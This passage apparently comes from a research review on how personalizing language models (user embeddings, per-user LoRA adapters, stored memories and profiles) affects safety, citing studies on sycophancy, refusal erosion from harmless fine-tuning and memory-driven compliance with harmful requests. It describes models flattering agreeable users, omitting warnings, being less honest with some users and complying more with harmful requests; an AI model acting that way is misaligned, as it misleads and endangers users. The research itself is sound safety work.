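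| Weight w on agreeableness | User picks the correction | Model gives it, β = 0.5 | Model gives it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 1.2 | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | under 0.1% |

The two users in the middle make similar choices, at 55% and 45%, but with β at 0.1 the model usually tells one of them about the flaw in the essay and usually doesn't tell the other. The model therefore becomes sycophantic even toward an ordinary user if their w is slightly above 1.

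Whether a real system crosses that threshold depends on the scale of its rewards. That scale varied widely between VPL's user vectors, so a shared lead of 1 point could decide the outcome for one user and hardly matter for another.

LoRe requires each user's weights to add up to one, but this doesn't prevent the weights from reversing a preference for correction over flattery. If one shared function scores a correction 1 point above flattery and another scores flattery 1 point above the correction, any user with more than half their weight on the second function will get more flattery than correction.

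### A preference carried past the data

The empty summaries that P-RLHF wrote for the three simulated users who preferred short ones were correct under the rule Li and colleagues had written into the simulation. But they also show how such a system can extend a preference beyond the examples it learned from. The three users' labels favored shorter summaries, and the model applied that preference so far that its summaries were useless. The users had never been shown an empty summary, so they had never rejected one. The other seven users preferred long summaries, and the generic embedding had learned to produce them, but this didn't set a minimum length for the three.

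Ruth's labels could have the same gap. Unless her data includes a comparison such as an eight-word answer about the painkiller with the warning against a four-word answer without it, her choices don't show that she would want to keep the warning. The experiment is an extreme case, because a real person's reward gap would be finite and the model would probably stop shortening its answers before it ran out of words. But it could drop the warning well before that.

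### Honesty as a type of user

Some datasets used to test user embeddings treat honesty as a user preference. Poddar and colleagues found few suitable public datasets of users who disagree, so they made their own from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with separate scores for several qualities. Each simulated user prefers whichever answer scores higher on one quality. In the version with two user types, those qualities are helpfulness and honesty. The version with four types, as Kim and Kim list them, adds instruction-following and truthfulness.

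In the data with two types of user, those who favor helpfulness prefer the more helpful answer even when it is less honest, and the reward model is scored as accurate when it predicts that choice. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, VPL predicted 76% of choices in this data, compared with 47% for a single reward model shared by all users. To reach that accuracy, its user vectors had to encode how much weight a user gives to honesty.

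The data also contains no pairs on which all users agree, because Poddar and colleagues removed them to test disagreement. In the two-type version, this removes every pair where one answer is both more helpful and more honest. A model trained on this version therefore gets only pairs where the more honest answer is the less helpful one.

This test is a reasonable way to find out whether a vector can separate users, but a higher score on it means a greater ability to vary honesty by user. When VPL's embedding collapsed, the system could not be less honest with some users than with others. SPL restored that ability by preventing the collapse. Poddar and colleagues don't propose offering an assistant that is honest only with people who ask for honesty, and they name the lack of realistic preference data as a key limitation.

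P-RLHF's tests covered values and safety less thoroughly. The six users in P-SOUPS differ in expertise, informativeness and style, so none of them wants anything false. On PRISM the judge played the user, so the test measured whether the user would be pleased. Li and colleagues highlight a conversation about drinking alcohol in which the user wanted the model to behave like a human friend. They thought only the personalized model responded appropriately, by acting as a good listener. A judge playing the user might well agree, but a doctor might also check what the answer left out.

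### Safety that differs by design

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to make safety depend on the user in image generators, not language models. They argue that a single standard can block a medical educator who needs accurate anatomy while giving a parent too little protection for a child. A language model computes each user's embedding from a written description of them, so the embeddings aren't learned from feedback. The method therefore relies partly on a user profile, although the image generator receives only the embedding.

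They simulated 1,000 users, drawing an age, gender, religion and state of mental and physical health for each. GPT-4.1-mini then predicted which of seven categories of content each user would want to ban: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking images and propaganda. They left illegal activity, intellectual property infringement and political content out of the personalization because they think these need the same limits for everyone.

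Lei and colleagues based the preference pairs on users' bans. For each harmful concept, a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe rewrite, and an image generator made a picture from each. On the unsafe prompt, a user who bans the category prefers the safe picture, and a user who allows it prefers the unsafe one. Each user's description became a vector of 4,096 numbers (16 kilobytes). Lei and colleagues kept the original image model fixed and trained one adapter, shared by all users, which takes the vector as input and adds its effect to that of the prompt.

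The table shows the share of images from SDXL, the larger of the two image models, that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate. SafetyDPO is an earlier method that trains the model to apply the same limits to every user.

| Model or user | Stated limits | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SDXL | None | 58% |
| SafetyDPO | The same for everyone | 47% |
| Man, 35, hearing impairment | Only non-consensual content | 39% |
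| Woman, 60, Christian, depression | Self-harm and sexuality | 33% |
| Man, 20, Christian, depression | Similar, but tolerates some violence | 29% |
| Man, 19, Buddhist, visual impairment | Hate, propaganda and violence | 16% |
| Girl, 5, intellectual disability | All seven categories | 10% |

The same weights produced four times as many flagged images for the most permissive user as for the strictest. But even the most permissive user got fewer than with SafetyDPO, so in this test the method made the generator safer for everybody, to different degrees. The results don't follow the stated limits exactly, since the 20-year-old tolerates more than the 60-year-old but got fewer flagged images.

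A stricter score, the pass rate, requires that an image contain nothing the user bans and still show what the user allows. The adapter's pass rate was 68% for users in the training data and 65% for new ones. In the best alternative, which used only text, a language model rewrote the prompt to suit the user and passed it to the SafetyDPO model. Its pass rates were 57% and 54%. The small drop for new users suggests that the adapter had learned to read descriptions and hadn't just memorized people, though the new users came from the same simulation. About a third of the adapter's images still failed.

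The model handled unfamiliar content less well than unfamiliar users. Lei and colleagues tested 21 harmful concepts that belong to the seven categories but were missing from training. With the strictest settings, a newer classifier flagged 35% of images for these concepts as unsafe, compared with 12% for familiar concepts. A child whose profile bans all seven categories would still get an unsafe image for about one in three prompts with these new concepts.

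Lei and colleagues also trained a version of the smaller image model that received only the user's age, religion, health and similar attributes, without the list of bans. The attributes alone reduced flagged images from 79% to 51%. Without the list, the model relied on links between attributes and bans in the training data. Those links came from GPT-4.1-mini's guesses about, for example, what a Christian with depression can bear to see. Lei and colleagues warn about stereotyping and recommend that real systems let users set their limits explicitly.

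Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, provide evidence from a language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They compared seven ways to adapt its language to how sensitive each PRISM participant is to toxic text. One of them has the same structure as P-RLHF's individual vectors. As the model writes, it adds a direction to the model's internal activations:

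Ruth's direction = population direction + γ × g × Ruth's offset

The population direction comes from preference pairs pooled across users, and the offset comes from Ruth's own choices through a Bradley-Terry model. The setting γ scales the offset. The factor g ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the size of Ruth's learned coordinates, which serves as a sign of their reliability. For an unknown user, g is 0, so only the population direction remains.

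Diaconescu and colleagues measured the difference in toxicity between an answer and the one the user had preferred, averaged over six categories such as insult and threat. On 200 prompts, each run three times, this method reduced the difference by 35%. Compared with several other methods, its effect was also more concentrated on the categories each user was sensitive to. A prompt with a safety instruction and examples reduced the difference by 47%, but partly by making the text safer for everyone. Results varied between demographic groups, and in one case the intervention moved answers further from what the group's members had preferred.

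So a vector learned from a person's choices can change how toxic a language model's text is for that person. But the study targeted toxicity, and it doesn't show whether a vector trained on Ruth's taste in length would also change it. It measured toxic wording, not refusals. Its sensitivity scores are also rough. They average the toxicity of the responses a person rated, with more weight on those the person disliked, so someone who happened to see more toxic responses can appear more sensitive.

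Researchers have also found that a language model's internal picture of its user affects which requests it refuses, as a written user profile can.

### How one user's feedback could reach another

When a P-RLHF table uses clusters, its users share those clusters as well as the language model's weights and the generic embedding. If a group of users moves one cluster toward permissive answers, answers also become more permissive for everyone else whose mixture includes that cluster. The effect of Ruth's row in the table can therefore change even if the row itself does not. Users of PReF and LoRe share reward functions in the same way.

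In P-RLHF's summary experiment, new users got the long summaries that most users wanted. That preference is harmless, but if most users had preferred answers without safety warnings, the same training would probably have made those answers the default.

Lin and Brown studied how far one type of user can dominate a shared reward. They prove that once a type supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned reward ranks everything exactly as that type does. The required share is

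(T − 1) / (T + N)

where T is the number of alternatives. To find N, take each pair that users disagree about, count how many alternatives the dominant type ranks between the two, and use the smallest count. With ten alternatives and N at 4, the type takes over at 64% of the data. If users disagree about two answers that the type ranks next to each other, N is 0 and the figure is 90%. These are upper bounds, so a smaller share may be enough.

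They then trained a reward on simulated control tasks in which one type of user supplied ten times as much data as any other. The reward overrated what the dominant type liked, as the theorem predicts, but it still ranked safe behavior above unsafe behavior because every simulated user did. Their method infers a user vector as VPL does. When one type dominated, the method's average performance fell by less than 0.02, where 1 is the performance of a system that knows the true safety rule, while methods that used the shared reward lost at least 0.1. Conditioning on the user prevented most of the dominant type's influence on the others, at least for preferences about the task.

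Safety degraded more easily than task performance in these tests. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the labels, safety violations increased but task performance hardly changed. They saw a similar pattern with less data overall, and with fewer pairs in each set used to infer a user's vector. Their explanation for the last result is that some pairs contain two unsafe options, and with few comparisons the encoder can wrongly infer that the user likes the less unsafe one. A company that tracks only user satisfaction might miss this kind of damage.

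Random reversals differ from a group of users deliberately rewarding unsafe answers, a case Lin and Brown leave to future work. With continued training on feedback, a model can also learn to target the users most susceptible to manipulation. Giving each user separate weights would stop feedback from spreading through shared weights, but it can reduce safety or reasoning ability (a "personalization tax").

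### Keeping safety the same for everyone

One remedy is a safety term in the reward that no user's taste can outweigh. Lin and Brown give conditions under which training on ordinary preferences produces one. They assume that each user's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, and that the shared part is −K for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. Let L be the number of steps in a sequence of behavior and m the largest size, positive or negative, that the personal part can have at any step. If

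K > 2 × L × m

then every user prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. A single reward learned from unlimited preference data will then also rank every safe sequence above every unsafe one. A corollary extends this to rewards that depend on a user vector. The proof is short. Personal rewards can differ between two sequences by at most 2 × L × m, so they can't make up for even one penalty larger than that.

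To apply the condition to the assistant in the essay example, we treat a whole answer as one step, so L = 1, and flattery as the unsafe option, with K = 1. We split the effect of agreeableness equally, so flattery gains w/2 and the correction loses w/2. Then m = w/2 and the condition becomes w < 1, which is the same tipping point as before. It holds for the user with w = 0.2 and fails for the user with w = 2.

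Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the ranking of the responses. If a developer capped w at 0.5 and kept β at 0.5, the most agreeable users would still get flattery 27% of the time. Reducing that to 0.1% would require the shared term to favor the correction by about 4 points instead of 1.

The theorem also requires users to agree about what is unsafe, and other studies suggest that they often don't. Diaconescu and colleagues start from evidence that people differ in what they find toxic, and Lei and colleagues treat seven categories of harm as personal. A user who wants help with a crime doesn't prefer the safe answer either. The data must also contain pairs that show the agreement. Poddar and colleagues made a dataset without such pairs by removing every pair that all users agree on.

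Lin and Brown's experiments don't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results. In one task, a simulated ball has to reach a target without entering hazardous areas. The labeled sequences have 16 steps and the personal reward is at most 1, so K would have to exceed 32. They set K to 10 because a larger penalty made it harder for the simulated agents to explore. The method still mostly worked, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary in practice.

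The method learns a range of behaviors from the crowd's preferences, each tied to a user vector, and handles a new task by switching between these behaviors. The table gives scaled task reward and violations, averaged over six control tasks. A reward of 1 matches a system that knows the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 matches a system with no safety signal.

| Safety signal | Task reward | Safety violations |
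|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| One shared reward from mixed preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Behaviors tied to user vectors, from mixed preferences | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| A reward from labels about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| The true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The best learned result came from labels that concerned only safety, with which a simple method did as well as one that was given the rule. A developer of an assistant could likewise ask people separately which answer is safer and which they like better, then train the embedding only on their answers to the second question. Labels cost money, however, and safety is harder to judge in medical advice than in control tasks with clear hazards. The only language test was very small, with one question and three categories of response. In that test, the method cut the safety cost from 0.24 to 0, but task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

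Another remedy is to leave the embedding unchanged and check every answer against a fixed limit. The check doesn't use the embedding, so it applies the same threshold to every user, and an auditor can test it separately. But it is only as accurate as its classifier. Lei and colleagues compared classifiers with human judgments, using the F1 score. Two widely used image classifiers, run together, scored 0.88 on standard harmful content but only 0.61 on harder categories such as propaganda. A newer model that can check for any category described in words scored 0.94 on the standard content and 0.89 on the harder categories.

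A filter for bad content can't detect what is missing from an answer. An empty summary would pass any toxicity filter, and so would a four-word answer about painkillers that omits the warning, or warm praise for a flawed argument. Catching these would require specifying what a good answer must contain, which is harder than listing banned content.

Both remedies leave open who decides what is fixed. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers. National and international law sets limits that neither companies nor users can change. Companies then add their own restrictions and requirements, and users can adapt the model within what remains. Under this scheme, Ruth can have her short answers, but her embedding can't remove a warning that the provider requires.

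The scheme assigns responsibility, but it doesn't say how to keep an embedding within the bounds, so a provider would still need something like separate safety labels or a filter. It also doesn't settle where the bounds should be. Flattery is usually legal, so the company would decide whether a user can have a more sycophantic model. Lei and colleagues also recommend blocking some content for every user, such as child sexual abuse material, but they let individual users permit hateful and harassing images. Gârbacea would treat content that harms third parties the same way for everyone, and that would probably include those images.

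## Giving each user a separately fine-tuned model

Training a separate adapter for each user keeps one person's feedback out of another's adapter. However, this training can weaken the model's refusals even if the user's data contains nothing harmful, and the provider has to check a separate adapter for every user.

### What the adapter learns

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is a family of methods that includes LoRA.

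OPPU starts from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned it on a task such as writing headlines, using data from many people other than the target user, and merged the result into the model's weights. They then froze those weights and trained a LoRA adapter on the target user's history. For a journalist, the history consists of past articles and their headlines, and the adapter learns to predict each headline from its article. If the history is only text, such as old tweets, the adapter learns to predict each next word.

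OPPU therefore learns from what people wrote or did, not from preference pairs. If trained on Ruth's messages, it would learn to write like her, which may not be how she wants it to answer. A provider can also train adapters on preference pairs.

Each user's adapter adds matrices B and A, with an inner width of 8, at two places in each of the model's 32 layers. It has 4.2 million parameters, the same number as the private adapters Sui and colleagues tested, or about 8 megabytes to store and load. Training 100 adapters one after another on a server with three graphics processors took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, or 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user, depending mainly on the length of the histories.

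Tan and colleagues want users to own their adapters. Ruth could train hers on her own laptop and never send the provider her history, as long as she doesn't also use a profile or retrieved messages on the provider's servers. This protects her privacy, but an outside auditor couldn't test an adapter that exists only on her laptop.

The OPPU evaluation used seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from people's histories, with the 100 most active users for each task. In one task, the model guesses which tag a person would give a film. The adapter raised accuracy from 48% to 60%, while a user profile raised it to 53%. In another, the model guesses which of two papers a researcher would cite. Accuracy was 66% without personalization, 68% with the adapter and 76% with the profile. Combining the adapter and profile gave 64% on films and 77% on citations. Neither the adapter nor the profile made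 much difference on headlines.

The adapter also helped with questions that had little to do with the user's history. When Tan and colleagues limited each researcher's history to the 100 least relevant items, adding a retrieved item to the prompt lowered citation accuracy to 63%, but an adapter trained on those items still scored 68%. This effect on unrelated questions could be a safety problem, because an adapter trained on Ruth's work messages is also active when she asks about medicines. The LaMP tasks don't test whether the adapter would change the model's answers about medicines.

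### Separate models compared with embeddings

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared separate reward models for each user with reward models that use user embeddings, on the same data. Each separate model was a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a LoRA adapter trained on one user's preference pairs.

The three datasets Dong and colleagues used differ in how much users disagree. In P-SOUPS, at least one of the six users differs from the others on every pair. In Personal-LLM, the users are simulated by eight existing reward models. At least one of these models differs from the others on 87% of pairs, but 30% or more of the models go against the majority on only 16% of pairs. From TL;DR, which contains human comparisons of Reddit summaries, they used the five people who had labeled the most comparisons. These five people disagreed on 49% of pairs.

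The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly when given the most training data. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) adds a network that learns to infer a user's taste from a few example choices.

| Method | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| One shared reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Shared model with a user ID in the text | 72% | 61% | 50% |
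| Three of the user's past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| A separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| User embeddings, as in P-RLHF | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Separate models did far better than one shared model where users disagreed, and slightly worse on TL;DR. User embeddings did better than both on all three datasets, which Dong and colleagues attribute to learning from all users at once. But on P-SOUPS, embeddings needed more data than separate models. With 1,000 training pairs, embeddings correctly predicted 55% of choices, compared with 74% for separate models.

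The averages also hide how badly the embeddings served one of the eight users in Personal-LLM, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the embedding model 57% and the separate model 71%. GPO predicted 81%, but fell below 50% for two other users. VPL had the same accuracy as the shared model for each of the eight users, to the nearest percentage point, which posterior collapse would explain.

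Fine-tuning on a small number of choices didn't improve predictions for new users. Dong and colleagues trained the shared model further on 30, 100 or 300 pairs from a new Personal-LLM user. The fine-tuned model predicted 71% to 73% of choices, while the unchanged shared model predicted 74%. GPO, which reads the pairs as input, reached 83% with 30 pairs. With 100 pairs it reached 85%, matching separate models trained on all of the user's data. If Ruth has labeled only fifty pairs, a method like GPO is probably a better choice than a new adapter.

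### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues also measured how much personalization reduces a reward model's performance on safety and reasoning, a loss called the "personalization tax". They fine-tuned a reward model that did well on both using users' choices, then tested it on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Fine-tuned on | Test | Before | Separate models | One shared model | Shared model with user ID |
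|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | Safety | 92% | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| | Reasoning | 84% | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| TL;DR | Safety | 92% | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| | Reasoning | 84% | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | Safety | 92% | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| | Reasoning | 84% | 77% | 58% | 54% |

The separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning after training on P-SOUPS, and lost nothing after training on TL;DR, where users mostly agree. The paper's abstract reports a safety loss of up to 20%, but the only safety losses that large are the 22-point drops of the two shared models.

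Fitting individuals can't fully explain the loss of safety, since a model trained for everybody lost more. Contradictory labels probably contributed. On P-SOUPS, the shared model was trained on conflicting preferences from different users, and its accuracy on their choices fell from 51% to 49% even as it lost safety. Each separate model had consistent labels, and accuracy rose from 51% to 66%.

These detailed results don't include user embeddings. The model with a user ID is the nearest comparison, but it never learned to use the ID on P-SOUPS, so its results can't show what a working embedding would do. Dong and colleagues also didn't use the reward models to train a language model. A lower safety score means that the reward model rates the worse answer above the better one more often, and a language model trained on those ratings might learn to give such answers.

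### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Language models can also become less safe when fine-tuned. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when every training example is harmless. It reports the same effect with Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to none of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and to 24% of them after one pass through Alpaca with LoRA. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figure rose from 1% to 12%.

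Their explanation is that harmless prompts also activate the weights that produce refusals. They prove that if the activation is strong enough, the training step can't be at right angles to those weights, so learning the harmless task also changes them. To look for this change, they trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to recognize harmful requests and the refusals that followed. After LoRA fine-tuning, its accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. This shows that the activations had moved, but a classifier trained on the new activations might still recognize the requests and refusals. The study of 138 fine-tuning runs on harmless data reports in its title that harmfulness "remains linearly decodable" while refusals degrade.

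Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model's weights changed during training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences, then subtracted the starting weights from each copy's weights to get a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

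Most of the loss of safety came late. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the weights' first large move along the danger direction, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. If Ruth's adapter behaves like this, a test after her first month could show no problem, and later training on the same sort of messages could still make it stop refusing harmful requests.

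Wang and colleagues also score how risky each training example is. They compute the weight change that one training step on the example would cause, then add up over all the adapted matrices

cosine(change, danger direction) − cosine(change, safety direction)

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. To use invented numbers, if an example's change has a cosine of 0.05 with the danger direction and 0.02 with the safety direction in one matrix, that matrix adds 0.03 to the example's risk.

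The cosine ignores the size of the change, which matters for users like Ruth. When Wang and colleagues included the size, examples with short answers got higher risk scores, though they didn't always do more damage. Earlier scoring methods have the same bias. A provider that used one to screen training data might discard much of Ruth's history because it is brief.

### How much safety is lost depends on the test

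In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The training made the answers more harmful, less harmful or no different in harmfulness, depending on the model, the data and the test.

Some apparent losses of safety were errors by the automatic judge. Qwen3-4B, trained on multiple-choice science questions, learned to answer with a single letter, and it often did the same when asked something dangerous. The judge marked many of these letters as unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. An adapter trained on Ruth's one-line messages could cause a similar false alarm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity (how improbable the text is according to another language model) to help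 identify incoherent answers.

The choice of questions can reverse the conclusion too. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers less often than the original model on one benchmark and more often on another. The judges also differed, with one counting harmful content and the other counting compliance. A model that answers a dangerous request with safe advice instead of refusing could therefore count as compliant but not harmful.

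Safety usually got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as before training. This is hard to reconcile with the late collapse in safety that Wang and colleagues found, since both studies included Qwen3-8B. The studies used different training data and safety scores, either of which could explain the discrepancy.

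OPPU's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also one-twentieth of the rate behind the Llama 2 result, and most of its user histories had only a few hundred items. Its adapters may therefore reduce the model's safety less, but a provider would have to measure this with users' own data.

### Protecting refusals during training

SaLoRA, the method that Li, Si and colleagues propose, stops an adapter from changing a layer's output in directions associated with refusals. They run about 300 harmful requests and safe replies through the original model and record each layer's output. A standard factorization finds the 32 directions that account for most of this output, which form the columns of a matrix U. SaLoRA then multiplies everything the adapter adds by

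C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and UUᵀ picks out the part that lies along the 32 directions. Suppose a layer has two outputs and the first is the safety direction. If the adapter tries to add (0.4, 0.7), C turns this into (0, 0.7).

After Alpaca training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 3.5% of the time with SaLoRA and 24% with plain LoRA. For Llama 3.1, the rates were 2.9% and 12%. SaLoRA also had higher accuracy on common-sense questions. But C makes training harder, and SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA until Li, Si and colleagues chose the adapter's starting values from the training data.

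The system also has to store those starting values, which doubles the storage from about 8 terabytes to 16 for a million users with adapters like OPPU's. Preparation took 7 minutes in the test, which is short compared with a three-hour training run but as long as the slowest OPPU adapter takes to train. A provider could compute C once for all users, because it depends only on the original model and the harmful requests, but would have to compute the starting values separately for each user.

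Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, tested several protective methods under harder conditions. They mixed 1,000 unsafe examples with 19,000 harmless ones because they had found that the damage from harmless data was inconsistent. SafeLoRA, an earlier method, projects some of the adapter's changes onto the directions in which alignment training moved the original model. Their method, CSULoRA, uses similar directions but shrinks the changes that lie outside them instead of removing them.

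| Method | Harmful requests not refused, Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful requests not refused, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3% | 3% |
| Plain LoRA | 61% | 49% |
| SaLoRA | 41% | 55% |
| SafeLoRA | 62% | 4% |
| CSULoRA | 2% | 1% |

SaLoRA helped on only one of the two models and SafeLoRA only on the other, so a provider can't assume that a protection that works on one base model will work on another. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues gave SaLoRA only 64 safety examples, which may have weakened it. CSULoRA worked on both models, but it lowered Llama's instruction-following score from 83% to 79%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a larger drop with SafeLoRA, whose safest version scored 46% on science questions with the smallest Llama model, compared with 55% for plain LoRA.

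### What separate weights isolate

If a user's history includes unsafe examples like those in the CSULoRA tests, training an adapter on it may stop the model from refusing that user's unsafe requests, but it will not change Ruth's adapter. However, a user who wants a model without refusals can train one privately, and no other user's data will counteract that training.

Users aren't completely isolated from one another, because OPPU trains the shared model on other people's data before it makes any adapters. Unwanted behavior learned at that stage carries over to every user's model.

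Each adapter can also fail differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama on four harmless datasets with checkable answers. The most accurate versions gave harmful answers to between 11% and 17% of the unsafe questions, compared with 9% before training. The datasets covered different tasks, not different people, but users' histories also differ, so a safe result for Ruth's adapter doesn't show that another user's adapter is safe.

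Repairs are also harder. If the provider corrects a fault in the frozen model, adding adapters trained on the old version to the new weights might undo the correction or cause other errors. Retraining a million adapters at OPPU's speeds would take one such server between 2,000 and 120,000 hours.

### Adapters with a shared part

A provider can also share half of the adapter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, do this in P-ShareLoRA. In place of a private B and a private A for each person, it uses

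Ruth's weights = W + B × A(Ruth)

with one B for all users. B sets the directions in which a layer's output can change, and Ruth's A determines how far it moves in each direction for a given input. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, the system stores 65,536 numbers for Ruth instead of 131,072. Everyone's preference pairs train B, but only Ruth's train her A.

This reduces the data needed from each user, because everyone's data contributes to learning B. But a person with unusual tastes may need a change that B doesn't allow. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far each user's model can fall short of the best one. One term in that bound is the distance between the user's true reward and the closest one the shared B can represent, and more data doesn't reduce that term.

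P-ShareLoRA was tested by training reward models on the choices of five people from the TL;DR data, with 5,373 comparisons each. On Llama 3 8B, its best version correctly predicted 74.7% of choices, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. On GPT-J, an older model, the results were 66.9% and 66.1%. The gains are small, as expected on a dataset where people mostly agree, and they don't measure any effect on refusals.

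Sharing B again lets one user's data affect another user's model, as shared clusters do in P-RLHF. But it also lets the provider protect all users' adapters at once. SaLoRA's matrix C multiplies B from the left, so a provider could apply it once to the shared B and keep every user's adapter out of the protected directions. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, and SaLoRA's poor result on Gemma is a reason to test it on each base model.

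*PER-PCS*, which the survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as an extension of OPPU, assembles a user's adapter from pieces that other users have shared. A piece that weakens refusals could affect every user whose adapter includes it, so the provider would need to record which adapters contain which pieces.

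## Describing the user in the prompt

Describing the user in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't weaken refusals the way training a private adapter can. But the description can change how the model interprets a question. If someone asks how to get into a locked car without the key, a stored note that they lost their keys last week makes the request look like an ordinary problem, even though the note can be true when the car belongs to somebody else.

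### From a conversation to an answer

Over several weeks, Ruth might mention that she is a nurse, that her back hurts and that she sleeps badly after night shifts. To use any of this later, an assistant has to extract it from the conversation, store it, retrieve it and add it to a prompt.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that do this. Mem0 picks out important facts from recent messages, using a summary of the conversation as background, and then adds, updates or deletes entries in its store. A-Mem keeps more detail. It writes a note for each memory, with keywords, tags and a description of the context, and links the note to related ones.

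When Ruth asks a question, a typical system converts the question and the stored notes into vectors, retrieves the notes whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds those notes to the prompt. Guo and colleagues used a template with instructions to reply in a natural, spoken tone and to use memories or personality details when appropriate, followed by the notes, a description of the user's personality and the question.

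A user profile summarizes the person as a whole, and a system can include it in the prompt for any question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, built profiles by having a language model extract details from a person's conversations, 5,000 tokens at a time.

Retrieval often returns notes that have nothing to do with the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested questions far from anything the user had discussed, such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS when the user had talked about cooking. The memory systems still returned notes, most of them only slightly similar to the question. On average, models also gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention is an imperfect guide to what influences an answer, but the answers also changed. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary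 personal references, GPT-4o-mini scored 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it.

Ruth could also write the text herself, so she would know exactly what it contained. She might give an instruction about style, such as "Keep answers under fifty words". A system that infers a profile might instead describe her, as in "Ruth is an impatient nurse with chronic pain". That description may be wrong, and it can include things she never said. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess people's politics from two weeks of ordinary conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

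The difference matters for safety because a description of a person can seem to justify a request in a way that an instruction about length can't. If Ruth asks about doubling the dose of a painkiller, the model might leave out a warning because the prompt describes her as a nurse, even though she never asked it to.

Commercial assistants draw on several kinds of personal data. The April 2026 version of *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* cites Google's documentation for Gemini Enterprise, which covers user profiles, saved memories, connected data sources and controls for administrators. Jain and colleagues cite 2025 reports that Gemini could use a person's search history and that Meta's AI app used activity on Facebook and Instagram. They couldn't test the companies' memory features directly because the features aren't available to developers through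 the programming interface. They also found little public information about how companies build profiles or use them in answers. The experiments therefore use researchers' own memory systems and profiles, and commercial ones may behave differently.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Guo and colleagues tested whether true, harmless memories make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, has 750 requests in eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. The memories come from long dialogues in which ten users talk about their hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems each retrieved three memories per request. For comparison, the models also answered the requests using the same prompt template without memories.

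An automatic judge counted a response as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave details that someone could act on. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of 160 sampled responses. The table shows how often each model gave harmful responses.

| Model | No memory | With memory, range over five systems | System with the smallest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | A-Mem |
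| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | Mem0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | Mem0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | Mem0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | Mem0 |

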